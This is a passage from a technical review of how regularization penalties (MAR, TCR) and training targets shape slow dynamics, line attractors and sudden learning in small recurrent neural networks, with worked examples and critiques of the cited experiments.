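Training can avoid this conflict by rescaling the network, since the penalty does not apply to the input weights or the readout. If the gate's input weights, its constant input and the readout weight all grow tenfold, w can shrink to 0.01 while the output stays correct. The penalty then falls from 5 to 0.0005. A small penalty therefore does not imply that the computing units have little influence on the memory.

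### How memory units keep gradients alive

Schmidt and colleagues prove two theorems that connect the dynamics of these networks to their gradients. One is the result from the first section that gradients cannot explode if a network settles where its Jacobians shrink every displacement. The proof bounds a weight's total influence on a late state, which acts through every earlier step. The contribution from k steps back passes through about k Jacobians. If each of them shrinks displacements to at most a fraction σ, and the activity never exceeds q, the contributions form a geometric series that sums to at most q/(1 − σ). For σ = 0.9 and q = 1 that is 10, however long the trial. The sum stays finite only because the contributions from distant steps vanish, so the same condition that prevents exploding gradients also makes the network forget.

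The other theorem adds memory units that store perfectly to computing units that meet these conditions on their own. Let m be a small displacement of the memory units and c a small displacement of the computing units. One step turns the pair (m, c) into

(m, S m + N c)

where S contains the active connections from memory units to computing units, and N describes the effect of the computing units on themselves and each other. The displacement m never changes. If S and N stay constant, as they do near a fixed point, c approaches (I − N)⁻¹ S m. With one unit of each kind, N = 0.5 and S = 0.2, it approaches 0.4 m. A change in the memory unit then alters the computing unit by 0.4 times as much after 30 steps or 3,000, whereas a change in the computing unit alone shrinks to a billionth of its size within 30 steps. Backpropagation multiplies by the same matrices, so the error signal at the end of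 a trial reaches an early memory state without fading.

Schmidt and colleagues state one part of the theorem too broadly when they conclude that the derivatives from memory units to computing units can never vanish. These derivatives are exactly zero when the memory unit's value is negative, because the rectifier then outputs zero. The norm of the Jacobian between two distant times is still always at least 1, because each memory unit preserves any change to its own value.

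The theorem also assumes that no computing unit can write to a memory unit, so it does not cover the addition solution. That network still has an eigenvalue of 1, because the gate writes to the memory but does not read from it. If the gate writes to the memory with weight w and also reads from it with weight s, the slow eigenvalue becomes approximately 1 + ws while both units are active. With w = s = 0.1 it is 1.0099, and a stored displacement doubles about every 70 steps. Mo analyzed this two-way leak. MAR limits it only through w, because s is a connection out of a memory unit.

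### Forty units against gated and orthogonal networks

Schmidt and colleagues tested MAR on the addition problem, the same problem with a product instead of a sum, and sequential MNIST, in which a network receives a handwritten digit one pixel at a time over 784 steps and then classifies it. The addition and multiplication problems each had 100,000 training and 10,000 test sequences. All networks had 40 units, and in the MAR networks 20 of these were memory units initialized to perfect storage.

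The experiments compared MAR networks with LSTMs, rectifier networks initialized with the identity matrix, and networks with a penalty that pushes the recurrent weights towards an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every displacement. The LSTMs had about four times as many trainable parameters and trained for up to 200 passes through the data instead of 100. On average, MAR networks did best on all three tasks. LSTMs did worse than even the identity-initialized networks. LSTMs with only ten units, which roughly equalized the number of parameters, did even worse.

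Most networks either solved the addition and multiplication problems or failed completely, so a better average largely means that more runs succeeded. On sequential MNIST, the best LSTM slightly outperformed the best MAR network. The result is therefore about how reliably small networks learn, not the best performance each design can reach.

One of the controls that helps to explain MAR's advantage was the same piecewise-linear network with every unit set to perfect storage at the start and no penalty afterwards. It did slightly better than the rectifier network with an identity start, but worse than MAR. Starting with a continuous attractor is therefore not enough to match MAR, and Schmidt and colleagues infer that training can destroy the attractor, as one would expect from Park and colleagues' argument about weight noise. However, the control started with 40 memory units and no computing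 units, so it differed from the MAR network in its starting point as well as in the penalty.

The other control applied a standard L2 penalty to the self-connections and incoming connections of half the units. It differs from MAR mainly in pushing A towards 0 instead of 1. These networks performed far worse on every task, and networks with an L2 penalty on all weights hardly learned anything. The benefit of MAR therefore does not come from smaller weights in general. However, the L2 penalty is not a neutral baseline. It damages memory, because a unit with a self-connection of 0 loses its own value in one step.

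This seems to contradict the linear theory, in which a penalty on the weights favored a line attractor. But the theory compares networks that already solve the task, and among those the line attractor has small weights when delays are long. A network that starts far from a solution never reaches one if the penalty removes its memory before the task loss has produced a useful gradient.

Schmidt and colleagues also varied the share of memory units. Performance was nearly optimal for any share between 0.3 and 0.6 on all three tasks, so they recommend one half.

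### Eigenvalues near 1 as a check on the penalty

The piecewise-linear design makes it possible to look for fixed points without the numerical search of Sussillo and Barak. Once we know which units are positive, the network is linear, and the only candidate for a fixed point is

z* = (I − A − W D)⁻¹ h

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive unit and a 0 for the rest. The candidate counts only if its own units have the assumed signs. A network of 40 units has about a trillion sign patterns, so checking all of them is impractical, but each check is exact. The formula breaks down when an eigenvalue equals 1, because the inverse no longer exists. Then there is either no fixed point in that region or a whole line of them.

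Schmidt and colleagues recorded the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Jacobian at each fixed point. In networks trained on the time series of a simulated neuron, these values clustered more tightly around 1 as the penalty grew. Networks trained on the three benchmarks showed the same pattern, but L2 networks did not. The weights also moved towards the values needed for perfect storage.

The memory units start training as perfect integrators and the penalty keeps them there, so an eigenvalue near 1 shows that the penalty worked, not that the tasks require a line attractor. The comparison with other networks also does not show whether the tasks require one, because many of those networks failed the tasks and so may not contain the mechanism needed to solve them.

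The measure also cannot identify a line attractor on its own. An eigenvalue with absolute value 1 can come from a slow rotation or from a value that flips sign at every step. In a line attractor, nearby activity must return to the line, and MAR does not make the computing units contract. If every unit stored its value perfectly, every state would be a fixed point and none would attract nearby states. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use the term "manifold attractor" only when the memory units are part of a larger system that converges.

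Given such convergence, the small errors that a soft penalty leaves matter less. An earlier analysis found that adding random noise to a trained network's weights left an approximate plane attractor in place, and Ságodi and colleagues point out that the persistent manifold theorem explains why.

### Reconstructing a neuron that fires in bursts

Controls that vary only the strength of the penalty are more informative about MAR. Schmidt and colleagues ran such an experiment on a simulated neuron with three variables: its voltage, a fast variable with a time constant of 1 millisecond, and a slow one with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. The neuron fires rapid bursts of spikes on top of a slow wave. They trained networks with 8 to 18 units to generate this pattern unaided, using a recording of only 1,500 time steps. Short-term prediction errors are a poor test of this ability, so they compared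 how often the real and the generated activity visited each region of state space, and how much power each had at each frequency.

Stronger penalties improved both measures. The error in the power spectrum fell sharply below 50 hertz, where the slow wave lies, but hardly changed above 50 hertz, where the spikes lie. The improvement at low frequencies was similar for a simulated heartbeat with fast spikes and slow waves. In the trained networks, the memory units followed the slow wave and the computing units produced the spikes. Networks without the penalty often settled at a fixed point, and those that kept moving tended to reproduce only the spikes. Networks trained with an orthogonality penalty instead tended to capture only the slow wave.

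This is the study's best evidence that MAR has an effect, because the tested strengths start at zero and the improvement appears where a slow unit should help. However, Schmidt and colleagues left out networks whose activity grew without limit, so the averages describe only the runs that stayed bounded. The division of labor between the two kinds of unit is more informative than the eigenvalues, because the penalty makes some units slow but does not require the network to use them for the slow wave.

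### The dendritic variant

*Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Brenner, Hess and colleagues, 2022) replaces each unit's single rectifier with a weighted sum of several rectifiers with different thresholds, modeled on the branches of a biological neuron. A network of M such units with b branches each is equivalent to an ordinary piecewise-linear network of M × b units, so the exact analysis still applies, but researchers can work with far fewer dimensions.

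In an example with 20 units trained on the bursting neuron, using the same penalty as before, the largest self-connection was 0.9987 with MAR and 0.6951 without it. On its own, a unit with this self-connection would have a time constant of about 770 steps in the first network and less than 3 in the second. The unit with the largest self-connection in the second network also followed the neuron's slow variable. Its self-connection was too weak to do this alone, so the slow rhythm must have come from the connections between units. A network trained without the penalty can therefore have slow dynamics that are not apparent from its self-connections.

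Other results from the same study make it unclear how much MAR matters. Brenner and colleagues trained their networks either with a probabilistic method that infers the hidden states or with backpropagation and teacher forcing, which replaces part of the state with recorded data at regular intervals. Teacher forcing gave clearly better reconstructions, and they used it without MAR on five of the six main data sets. On one of these five, the bursting neuron, the mismatch between real and generated activity was 0.61 for the unpenalized dendritic network, compared with 2.83 to 6.36 for four rival methods.

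MAR is thus not necessary for the problem on which it first proved useful. The two studies are hard to compare, because Brenner and colleagues trained on 100,000 time steps instead of 1,500 and used more units. The penalty may help most when data are scarce or when the training method gives weak information about slow changes. The study did not vary the penalty separately from the training method, so it cannot test this explanation.

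### Training on tens of thousands of steps

By 2026 the penalty had changed. Hess, Götz and Durstewitz (2026), in *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, use a network whose nonlinear part passes through a separate hidden layer:

z(t) = A z(t−1) + W max(0, V z(t−1) + b) + C u(t) + h

V carries activity from the units into the hidden layer, and W carries the result back. The new penalty acts on the memory units' entries in both matrices, and so on both what these units send and what they receive. A separate term discourages direct readout from the memory units. During training, the method corrects the state towards the data through the readout, which would overwrite the value stored in a memory unit with a strong readout weight.

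With an infinitely strong penalty, the memory units would store perfectly but would be cut off from the rest of the network and from the output, whereas in the original version they could still influence the computing units. A soft penalty therefore matters even more here, and Hess and colleagues achieve it by weighting the terms differently. With 128 hidden units, an error in a memory unit's self-connection adds about 49,000 times as much to the penalty as an error of the same size in one of its incoming weights. The penalty holds the self-connections near 1 but barely constrains the gate connections, which eases the conflict in the addition example.

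Hess and colleagues also initialize every self-connection between 0.999 and 0.99999, equivalent to time constants of 1,000 to 100,000 steps, and pass it through a tanh that keeps it below 1. Training can then bring the self-connections as close to perfect storage as needed, but on their own they can never make the activity grow.

Hess and colleagues' main contribution is a faster way to train recurrent networks. Ordinary backpropagation through time must compute one state after another. The new method starts with a guess of the whole sequence and corrects it by Newton's method, with each correction spread across parallel processors. This process fails for chaotic systems, where small errors grow, so Hess and colleagues limit the errors by mixing a fraction of the recorded data into the state at each step. The method ran up to 870 times faster than sequential training. For sequences of 32,768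 steps, it trained a network in about 10 minutes instead of about 34 hours.

Hess and colleagues tested a network on a chaotic weather model with six variables and an added slow driving force that repeats every 15,000 steps. The network had ten units, four of them memory units, and received the six variables but not the force. Training on longer sequences, with the total data per update held fixed, brought the network's long-run behavior closer to that of the weather model. In a network trained on long sequences, the memory units tracked the hidden force, while a network trained on short sequences did not capture it. Memory units are therefore not sufficient, because the training sequences must cover enough of the slow process for the network to learn what to hold.

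The memory units in this network carry a wave that never stops. Their state moves slowly around a loop instead of resting at a stored value, so they are not a line attractor in the strict sense. A rotation with a period of 15,000 steps turns by only 0.0004 radians per step, and weights that differ by about that much from the values needed for perfect storage can produce it. The same penalty therefore allows either a resting memory or a slow oscillation, and only analyzing the trained network can show which one it has learned.

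The comparison with other models says little about the size of MAR's effect. Hess and colleagues added the penalty to models that are linear during training and nonlinear only in their readout, with these results on the weather model (lower scores are better, and the numbers after ± show the typical spread across ten runs):

| Model | Long-run mismatch | Error over the next 128 steps |
|---|---|---|
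| Linear, diagonal A | 8.8 ± 1.8 | 0.26 |
| Linear, diagonal A, with MAR | 9.1 ± 2.2 | 0.41 |
| Linear, full A | 7.8 ± 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Linear, full A, with MAR | 9.9 ± 3.8 | 0.32 |
| Nonlinear, with MAR | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 0.17 |

MAR did not improve the linear models and made their short-term predictions worse, so MAR alone cannot explain why the nonlinear network did much better. Hess and colleagues report no nonlinear network without MAR, so how much MAR contributed to that network's success is unknown.

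The earlier advice to make half the units memory units did not hold here either. The best settings used 9 memory units out of 10 on a simulated food chain and 14 out of 15 on voltage recordings from rat or mouse neurons, both with weaker penalties. The hidden layer supplies the nonlinearity in this design, which may explain why so few units need to be left unpenalized.

Researchers would need to vary both penalties on the same task to find out whether MAR also makes networks learn faster and how it compares with TCR. Park and colleagues find that limit cycles, like line attractors, can preserve gradients over long delays.

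### Smoothing the landscape along stored rings

MAR specifies the weights of a continuous attractor one by one, whereas another kind of objective specifies a property of the dynamics and lets optimization find the weights. *Simultaneous embedding of multiple attractor manifolds in a recurrent neural network* (Agmon and Burak, 2023) applied this idea to a network that has to hold several ring attractors at once.

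Agmon and Burak use the example of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location. The same cells represent different locations in different environments, so a single network needs a separate continuous attractor for each environment. They simplified each environment to a circular track. With a single track, neurons that represent nearby places excite each other and inhibit the rest, which produces a bump of activity that can rest anywhere on the ring. To store several tracks, they assigned the neurons to places in a new random order for each track and added up the resulting weights. Even one additional track disturbs the original ring, because its weights act as fixed errors there and make the bump drift towards one of a few preferred positions.

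Because the connections are symmetric, such a network has an energy, a number that its activity can never increase. A ring of fixed points corresponds to a level path through the energy landscape, and drift corresponds to activity rolling downhill along an uneven one. The two-unit line attractor from the first section gives a small version of this. When both units are active and inhibit each other with weight −w, the energy is

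E = ½x₁² + ½x₂² + w x₁x₂ − x₁ − x₂

At w = 1, the network's energy is −0.5 everywhere on the segment x₁ + x₂ = 1. At w = 0.99, it is −0.5025 in the middle and −0.5 at the ends, so every stored value slides towards the middle. A loss that measures how much the energy varies along the segment would be lowest at w = 1, and nobody would need to specify that weight in advance.

Agmon and Burak use 600 neurons. They calculate the energy of the bump at every position on every track, then look for changes to the weights that make all these energies equal. The energy of a fixed activity pattern depends linearly on the weights, so this gives a set of linear equations. Ten tracks with 600 positions each yield 6,000 equations for nearly 180,000 independent weights. These equations have many solutions, and Agmon and Burak choose the one that changes the weights least.

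A single correction reduced the drift but did not remove it, because the new weights also change the shape of the bump, which shifts the energies again. Agmon and Burak therefore correct the weights in repeated rounds. In each round, they hold the center of the bump in place, let the rest of the activity settle, measure the energy and adjust the weights. After four rounds, the variation in energy had fallen by almost four orders of magnitude. When the network stored only a few tracks, five rounds made the change in firing rates during three seconds without input almost a thousand times smaller than in the uncorrected network. The network could still hold about 20 tracks.

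This shows that interference between stored rings does not have to cause rapid drift, which earlier work had treated as unavoidable. It does not show that a network would develop such rings by learning a task, because Agmon and Burak build the rings into the starting weights and their loss only levels them. The method also relies on symmetric connections, since networks without them generally have no such energy. The corrected weights are finely tuned, as Agmon and Burak acknowledge, and random changes would make the landscape uneven again. They leave open whether some of the many other solutions to their equations would tolerate such changes better.

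## Experiments with a penalty on changing activity

MAR prescribes the weights of the memory units, so it works only in networks whose equations contain those weights. A penalty on how much the activity changes avoids this restriction. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) propose such a penalty, called temporal consistency regularization (TCR), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*. The idea came from their study of learning curves, which showed that networks often make no progress on a memory task for hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data) and then improve within a few.

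### A plateau and a sudden jump

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained the piecewise-linear network of Schmidt and colleagues on the addition problem, with 40 units, trials of 40 steps and no penalty. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.04 of the true sum. In one typical run, accuracy stayed low for 120 epochs and then rose steeply.

The networks left the plateau at an accuracy of about 8%. A network that always answered 1, the average sum, would be correct in 7.8% of trials. On the plateau, the networks had therefore probably learned only the average answer.

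The researchers searched for slow points throughout training, starting from 500 states that the network visited. Around epoch 120, the slow points moved into a new arrangement within a few epochs, and the rest of training only refined it. They call this kind of event geometric restructuring. The search never brought the speed to zero, so the points were slow but not necessarily fixed.

A network can also restructure its dynamics without lowering the loss. In another run, the loss stayed on a plateau for about 2,500 epochs. Near epoch 800 it spiked briefly and returned to its old level, but a second arm of slow points had appeared. By the time the loss fell, the slow points formed a sheet resembling a plane. The weights changed abruptly during the spike and the drop, but little in between.

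To find out why the plateau lasts so long, Haputhanthri and colleagues compared the direction of each weight update with the direction from the current weights to the final ones. In 19 networks, the two directions were much closer after the jump than before it. They conclude that gradient descent is good at refining a slow structure but poor at finding one, so fixing vanishing gradients would not remove the plateau. But the measure favors late updates, because the final weights are where those updates led. An early update toward a different solution would also score badly.

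### Watching a line form in one variable

In a network of 40 units, it is hard to see how the slow structure forms. Haputhanthri and colleagues therefore trained networks whose recurrent weights have rank one, W = m nᵀ/N, where m and n are vectors and N is the number of units. All recurrent signals in such a network pass through a single number, κ = nᵀr/N, a weighted average of the activities r. Multiplying the network's equation by nᵀ/N gives an equation for κ alone. Without input it is

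τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ nᵢ tanh(mᵢ κ + hᵢ)

Here τ is a unit's time constant and hᵢ is its constant input. The network's output is κ. Because the right-hand side depends only on κ, a plot of velocity against κ shows everything the network can remember for longer than a few time constants.

The term −κ is the leak, and the sum is the feedback. Each unit contributes an S-shaped curve with its own position and steepness. To solve the addition problem, the network has to hold any sum between 0 and 2, so these curves must add up to nearly κ over that whole range. The feedback then nearly cancels the leak and the velocity curve stays flat near zero, forming an approximate line attractor. In the researchers' example, the curve was not flat at epoch 1,000, and the flat stretch appeared over the next 200 epochs, during the jump in performance.

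They measured this with a *flatness score*, the total length of the intervals of κ where the velocity and its slope are both smaller than 0.2 in absolute value. The slope condition excludes places where the velocity crosses zero steeply, as it does at an ordinary stable fixed point. Without feedback, the velocity is −κ and its slope is −1 everywhere, so the score is 0.

The threshold is loose if time is measured in units of τ. A trial lasts 20 time constants, and in that time a speed of 0.2 would move a stored number by 4 units, twice the range of the task. A high score therefore means that much of the range is nearly flat, but the network may still be unable to hold a number there.

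Of 100 rank-one networks, 97 learned the task, and their flatness scores jumped at the same time as their accuracy. The flatness score had an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.99 with training time, measured relative to the jump, and 0.87 with test accuracy. This correlation equals 1 when one quantity always rises with the other.

The first figure shows that the flat region grew steadily, but any steadily growing quantity would have a similar correlation with time. The second figure is less surprising than it seems, because these networks have no other way to do the task. A single variable that follows a differential equation cannot oscillate, which rules out limit cycles, so κ must stay near the stored value. The experiment provides evidence about how a line attractor forms when the network needs one, but not about whether an unrestricted network would develop one.

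Haputhanthri and colleagues also suggest that the growth is self-reinforcing, since small extensions of the flat region reduced the loss and further extensions immediately followed. This is plausible because the flat region preserves the error signal across the delay for the numbers stored there, which gives training a usable gradient for extending the region.

### A line without a bifurcation

A *bifurcation* occurs when a small change in the weights alters the number or stability of a network's fixed points or limit cycles. For example, a single tanh unit with feedback α has a bifurcation at α = 1, where its only fixed point becomes unstable and two stable ones appear beside it. Researchers have often attributed sudden learning to bifurcations, as did an earlier version of this work, *Why Do Recurrent Neural Networks Suddenly Learn?* (Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues, 2024).

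Results from the rank-one networks changed that view. Since κ is a single variable, the researchers could find the number of fixed points by counting how often the velocity curve crosses zero. The average number rose sharply at the jump, as the earlier account would predict. But about a fifth of the 97 networks had only one fixed point during and after the growth of the flat region, because the curve flattened close to zero without crossing it again. At the end of training, at least half of the networks had just one fixed point, so many of the others must have gained extra fixed points and then lost them.

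The count could miss some crossings because it used 100 values of κ between −3 and 3, a spacing of 0.06, and a curve that lies almost on zero could cross it twice between neighboring values. The true share without a bifurcation may be smaller than a fifth. Even so, accuracy was clearly related to flatness but not to the number of fixed points. We expect this from the persistent manifold theorem, because small weight changes can rearrange the fixed points on a line while the dynamics along the line stay slow.

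Separate memories are different because a network that stores ten items as ten stable states has to acquire those states, and each new one changes the number of fixed points. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) studies a classic memory network that strengthens connections between units active at the same time. In that network, the same kind of bifurcation both creates and destroys memories.

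### Why a slow point appears suddenly

*Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) explains sudden learning for the simplest slow structure, a single ghost. It shows that the one-variable model of Kurtkaya and colleagues, dx/dt = x² + r, describes the flow near a ghost in any network. At a ghost, the squared speed ½|F|² has a minimum, so its gradient JᵀF is zero, and a small displacement in any direction does not change the velocity along the flow to first order. The speed along the flow is therefore a constant plus a term that grows with the square of the distance from the minimum. Activity in all other directions decays, leaving one variable. After rescaling, r is the minimum speed multiplied by the curvature of the flow.

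The output switches on at the required time T when r equals r* = π²/(4T²). While r is larger than this, the output switches on too early, at time T√(r*/r), and the gradient of the loss is proportional to r^(−3/2). The gradient is therefore weak when r is far above r* and grows as r approaches it. Under gradient descent with small steps, r^(5/2) falls at a constant rate, so r falls fastest near the end.

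Dinc and colleagues ran a simulation with T = 100, starting from r = 10r*. At the start of training, the output switches on at time 32. The formula gives a switch time of 50 after 90% of the training needed and 75 after 99%. The loss in the simulation fell abruptly around epoch 1,500, close to the formula's 1,535. Because r was never negative, no fixed point appeared or disappeared.

A rank-one tanh network with 100 units behaved similarly. The loss dropped as a ghost formed, and the network had exactly one fixed point at every epoch. With a higher learning rate, a bifurcation created a pair of fixed points that trapped the state before it could switch the output on. The gradient nearly vanished, and learning stopped. This can happen without saturated units. In a full-rank network that got stuck, most activities were well within the responsive range of tanh.

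This is the flat region of the toy model, and Dinc and colleagues trace it to overconfident outputs, which small weight changes do not affect. When they trained 100 rank-one networks at a high learning rate, 74 learned the task at some point, but 48 were stuck at the end. Making the output respond more gradually to κ let the stuck networks recover. Leaving the recurrent weights unrestricted raised the highest workable learning rate almost a hundredfold.

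Tasks with separate answers can involve both processes. A rank-two network that had to report one of two cues after a delay first underwent a bifurcation that created a stable state for each answer. It could then tell the cues apart but responded too early. The loss dropped a second time when a ghost formed for each cue and delayed the response.

The model covers timing better than memory for a number. A ghost is an isolated minimum of speed that every state eventually passes through, while a line attractor needs an interval of slow states. Dinc and colleagues note that their definition would need changes to include lines of slow points. Their account therefore explains why learning to wait can be sudden, but offers only an analogy for how the flat region in the addition networks grows. Slow regions also can't be the only cause of sudden learning, because transformers, which access earlier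 inputs directly instead of carrying a state forward, show the same plateaus and drops (*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, 2025).

### From slow units to a penalty on change

If plateaus last because gradient descent takes a long time to find slow structures, an extra loss term might help it find them sooner. Haputhanthri and colleagues first looked for signs that a jump was near. In the addition problem, changing the strength of ordinary weight decay by orders of magnitude did not consistently change the length of the plateau. Smaller training batches shortened it, but randomly changing the weights just beforehand did not trigger the jump in the few networks they tried. The most reliable sign was the appearance of ramping units, whose activity slowly rises or falls throughout a trial.

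Such units could be a by-product of learning, so the researchers tested whether they help by imposing slow units with MAR. Networks whose memory units started at perfect storage had almost no plateau. Networks that started from ordinary weights and had only the penalty also learned sooner, and the jump occurred closer to their starting weights. In networks with both the special start and the penalty, the researchers could read out the two marked numbers from the memory units throughout a 60-step trial, but less well from the computing units.

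TCR keeps the slowness and drops the prescribed weights. It adds the following term to the task loss, multiplied by a strength λ:

(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ (xᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t−1))²

The inner sum runs over a chosen set of memory units, usually half the network, and x is the state. The penalty depends only on the activity during a trial, so it works for tanh networks with fixed time constants and for LSTMs, which both lack the weights that MAR constrains. Haputhanthri and colleagues mention earlier uses of similar penalties in computer vision and in a recurrent network trained to produce muscle activity, where the penalty encouraged simpler solutions.

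TCR penalizes every change in a memory unit's activity, including useful ones, whereas MAR does not penalize the unit for adding up its inputs. Suppose a memory unit in the addition problem rises from 0 to 0.3 at the first marker and to 0.9 at the second. In a 40-step trial, its TCR penalty is (0.3² + 0.6²)/40, or about 0.011. A unit that climbs evenly from 0 to 0.9 over the trial has a penalty of only about 0.0005, although it has not stored either number. A unit that never responds to anything has a penalty of zero.

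TCR therefore does not require a line attractor. The task loss has to give different numbers different resting states, and noise or variation in the training trials has to make activity return to a line after a disturbance. As with MAR, a network can also reduce the penalty by rescaling, here by shrinking the activity of the memory units and enlarging the readout weights.

### Shorter plateaus in the addition problem

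The main test on the addition problem compared ten networks trained with TCR and ten trained without it. Each had 40 units, half of them memory units, and was trained for 500 epochs. More of the networks with TCR left the plateau, and they left it earlier. Stronger penalties shortened the plateau further. In an example network, a second arm of slow points again appeared when the plateau ended.

Networks learned faster with MAR than with TCR. They almost skipped the plateau when trained with MAR or when their memory units started at perfect storage, although the gap to TCR narrowed as λ increased. MAR has this advantage because the designer already knows that the addition problem needs units that add up their inputs. MAR supplies these units, while a network trained with TCR has to learn them.

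Later in training, once the slow structure was in place, stronger TCR penalties often slowed learning. This fits the formula, since the penalty opposes the changes the network must still make to its memory at the two markers. Reducing the penalty's strength during training might avoid this slowdown, and Haputhanthri and colleagues list control of the strength over time as future work.

The same penalty shortened the plateau in 50 LSTMs on the addition problem, which is evidence that TCR does not depend on one kind of unit. The measurements cover only error, accuracy and the speed of learning, so it is unclear whether the LSTMs formed a line attractor, or whether TCR changed one they would have formed anyway.

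### Starting from strong random connections

The largest effect appeared in networks that are hard to train from the start. Haputhanthri and colleagues used N = 50 tanh units with a fixed time constant and drew the initial recurrent weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation g/√N, where g = 4. Very large networks of this kind are chaotic when g exceeds 1, so small differences between states grow and disrupt any memory. The network received pulses in two channels and had to indicate which channel had delivered more.

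After 30,000 epochs, none of the 20 networks without TCR had left the plateau. With TCR on half the units, 14 of 20 learned the task. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This result depends heavily on the starting weights. With a standard, weaker initialization, networks learned the same task without TCR, and in a 300-epoch comparison the penalty made them only slightly faster and more accurate. Haputhanthri and colleagues call the benefits "incremental at best" when a network starts close to a solution or outside the chaotic regime. TCR thus mainly helps networks that start from poor initial weights, and a researcher who can choose those weights may not need it.

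Weight decay also helped some strongly connected networks to learn, but TCR seems to work differently. Weight decay often substantially shrank the singular values of W, which measure how much the matrix stretches activity in different directions, before the network learned. This probably helped by moving the network out of the strongly connected regime. TCR changed the singular values less and tended to preserve the largest ones. Large singular values do not prove that a trained network is still chaotic, and the researchers leave open whether TCR removes the chaos or makes use of it.

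Haputhanthri and colleagues compare TCR with weight decay and MAR, but not with a penalty on the size of the activity. In a strongly connected network, activity that fluctuates less is usually also smaller, so TCR may work partly by keeping activity small in half the units. Comparing it with a penalty on size would show whether slowness itself makes the difference.

### A local rule that creates fixed points

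The gradient of TCR is simple enough to use without backpropagation through time. If we treat the previous activity as fixed and ignore the slope of the tanh function, reducing the squared change of unit i gives this update for the weight from unit j to unit i:

ΔWᵢⱼ = −λ (rᵢ(t) − rᵢ(t−Δt)) rⱼ(t−Δt)

If unit i has just become more active, the update lowers its weights from units with positive activity and raises its weights from units with negative activity, so the same pattern of activity then drives unit i less strongly. The rule uses only the activities of the two connected units at two neighboring moments. Haputhanthri and colleagues therefore suggest that synapses might be able to carry it out, though there is no direct evidence that they do.

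The test network had 400 tanh units with strong random connections and no task. Each of 25 cues was a brief pulse through random, untrained input weights that pushed the network into some state. The cues came in random order, and the rule adjusted the weights for a short time after each pulse ended. Each cue ended up with its own stable fixed point. After as few as 12 passes through the cues, the largest eigenvalue at each of these points was no longer positive. Presenting a cue again later brought the state near that cue's fixed point, where it settled and stayed.

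The researchers chose the number 25, so the experiment does not measure the network's capacity. They also do not know what keeps longer training from driving all the recurrent weights to zero, which would satisfy the rule perfectly once the network's activity had died away. They suggest adding random weight changes or varying λ to prevent this.

### One penalty, several geometries

The 25 points are the clearest evidence that a penalty on change does not determine the shape of the memory. The cues were separate items that the training did not connect, so there was no reason for a line to form. In the addition problem, where nearby sums need nearby states, the slow points spread out instead and in some runs resembled a plane. TCR also sped up learning of the task with three on-off signals, whose known solution has eight separate stable states. In each case, the cues and required answers determine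 which states the network must keep apart, and the penalty encourages it to slow down at those states.

This flexibility makes TCR more widely applicable than MAR, but its results are less predictable. A designer who wants a line attractor must also choose a task with a continuous range of values, then examine the trained network. Haputhanthri and colleagues suggest that the penalty could be harmful where the solution needs fast activity, such as producing a sine wave.

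There is little evidence that TCR affects the quality of a line attractor. The 97 rank-one networks used to link flatness to accuracy were trained without the penalty, so the study does not establish whether TCR makes the flat region flatter or lowers its drift speed. The plots of slow points under TCR come from an example network. The experiments show that networks trained with TCR find a slow structure sooner, but the final structure may not hold a number for longer.

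All the networks trained on tasks had 40 or 50 units, and the tasks were synthetic. The comparison of TCR with MAR on the addition problem used trials of 40 steps, far shorter than the 784-step digit sequences on which Schmidt and colleagues tested MAR. Larger networks may leave the plateau more easily without a penalty, as the higher-rank networks of Dinc and colleagues did, in which case a penalty would help them less. Natural data such as text would be a harder test, because some units must change quickly with every word while others hold the total, and the network would have to learn which units should be slow.

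## Experiments that change what the network must output and for how long

A researcher can change only the targets, or how long the loss compares the network's outputs with them, instead of adding a penalty like MAR or TCR.

### One target or many

In Qian and Pehlevan's linear network, the output at time t after a pulse of size z is z f(t), where f(t) = cᵀe^(At)b. The number of targets matters because the loss fixes f only at the delays it includes, whether that is one delay (the final answer) or three.

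If the output must instead be exactly right throughout an interval, A must have an eigenvalue of exactly 0. The function f is a sum of exponentials, possibly multiplied by powers of t, so if it equals 1 throughout an interval, it equals 1 for all time. It must then contain a constant term, which only a zero eigenvalue can produce.

This conclusion is weaker if small errors are allowed. The function 1 − (1 − e^(−t))⁵⁰ is a sum of 50 decaying exponentials, and it stays within 0.1% of 1 for two time units, even though the slowest of them, e^(−t), falls to 14% in that time. But the coefficients in the sum reach about 10¹⁴, so even tiny noise would swamp the result. A target at every moment therefore favors a slow direction but doesn't strictly require one.

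### A fed-back output that becomes a line

Strock, Hinaut and Rougier (2019), in *A Robust Model of Gated Working Memory*, trained networks to output a stored number at every time step. At each step the network receives a new random number V between −1 and 1 and a trigger T, which is 1 about once in a hundred steps and 0 otherwise. The output M must equal the number that arrived with the latest trigger, so the network typically has to ignore about 99 numbers between triggers.

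The network is a reservoir of 1,000 tanh units, whose recurrent weights keep their random starting values. Its output feeds back into the units through another set of random weights. Training adjusts only the readout weights, by linear regression on 25,000 time steps. During those steps, the researchers feed back the correct output instead of the network's own (a form of teacher forcing).

This turns a memory problem into a copying problem, because between triggers the correct output equals its value one step earlier, which the feedback supplies. The regression therefore fits readout weights to copy the fed-back value m to the output, giving an output g(m). When the network later runs on its own output, m(t+1) = g(m(t)), and every m with g(m) = m is a resting value. If g(m) = m for every m between −1 and 1, the resting values form a line, and the slope of g there is 1, as marginal stability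 requires.

The number has to pass through this loop because the reservoir loses information quickly. The largest eigenvalue of its recurrent weights has an absolute value of 0.1, so in the long run those weights alone would shrink a small displacement about tenfold at each step. Precision fell when the researchers made this eigenvalue larger.

Strock and colleagues explain the mechanism with a hand-built network of three units, where a is large and b is small:

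X₁ = tanh(bV)
X₂ = tanh(bV + aT)
X₃ = tanh(bM + aT)
new M = (X₁ − X₂ + X₃)/b

Without a trigger, X₁ and X₂ are equal and cancel, leaving tanh(bM)/b, which is almost exactly M because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs. With a trigger, the large a pushes X₂ and X₃ close to 1, so they cancel instead and leave tanh(bV)/b, which is almost V. The trigger thus replaces the stored number M with the current input V.

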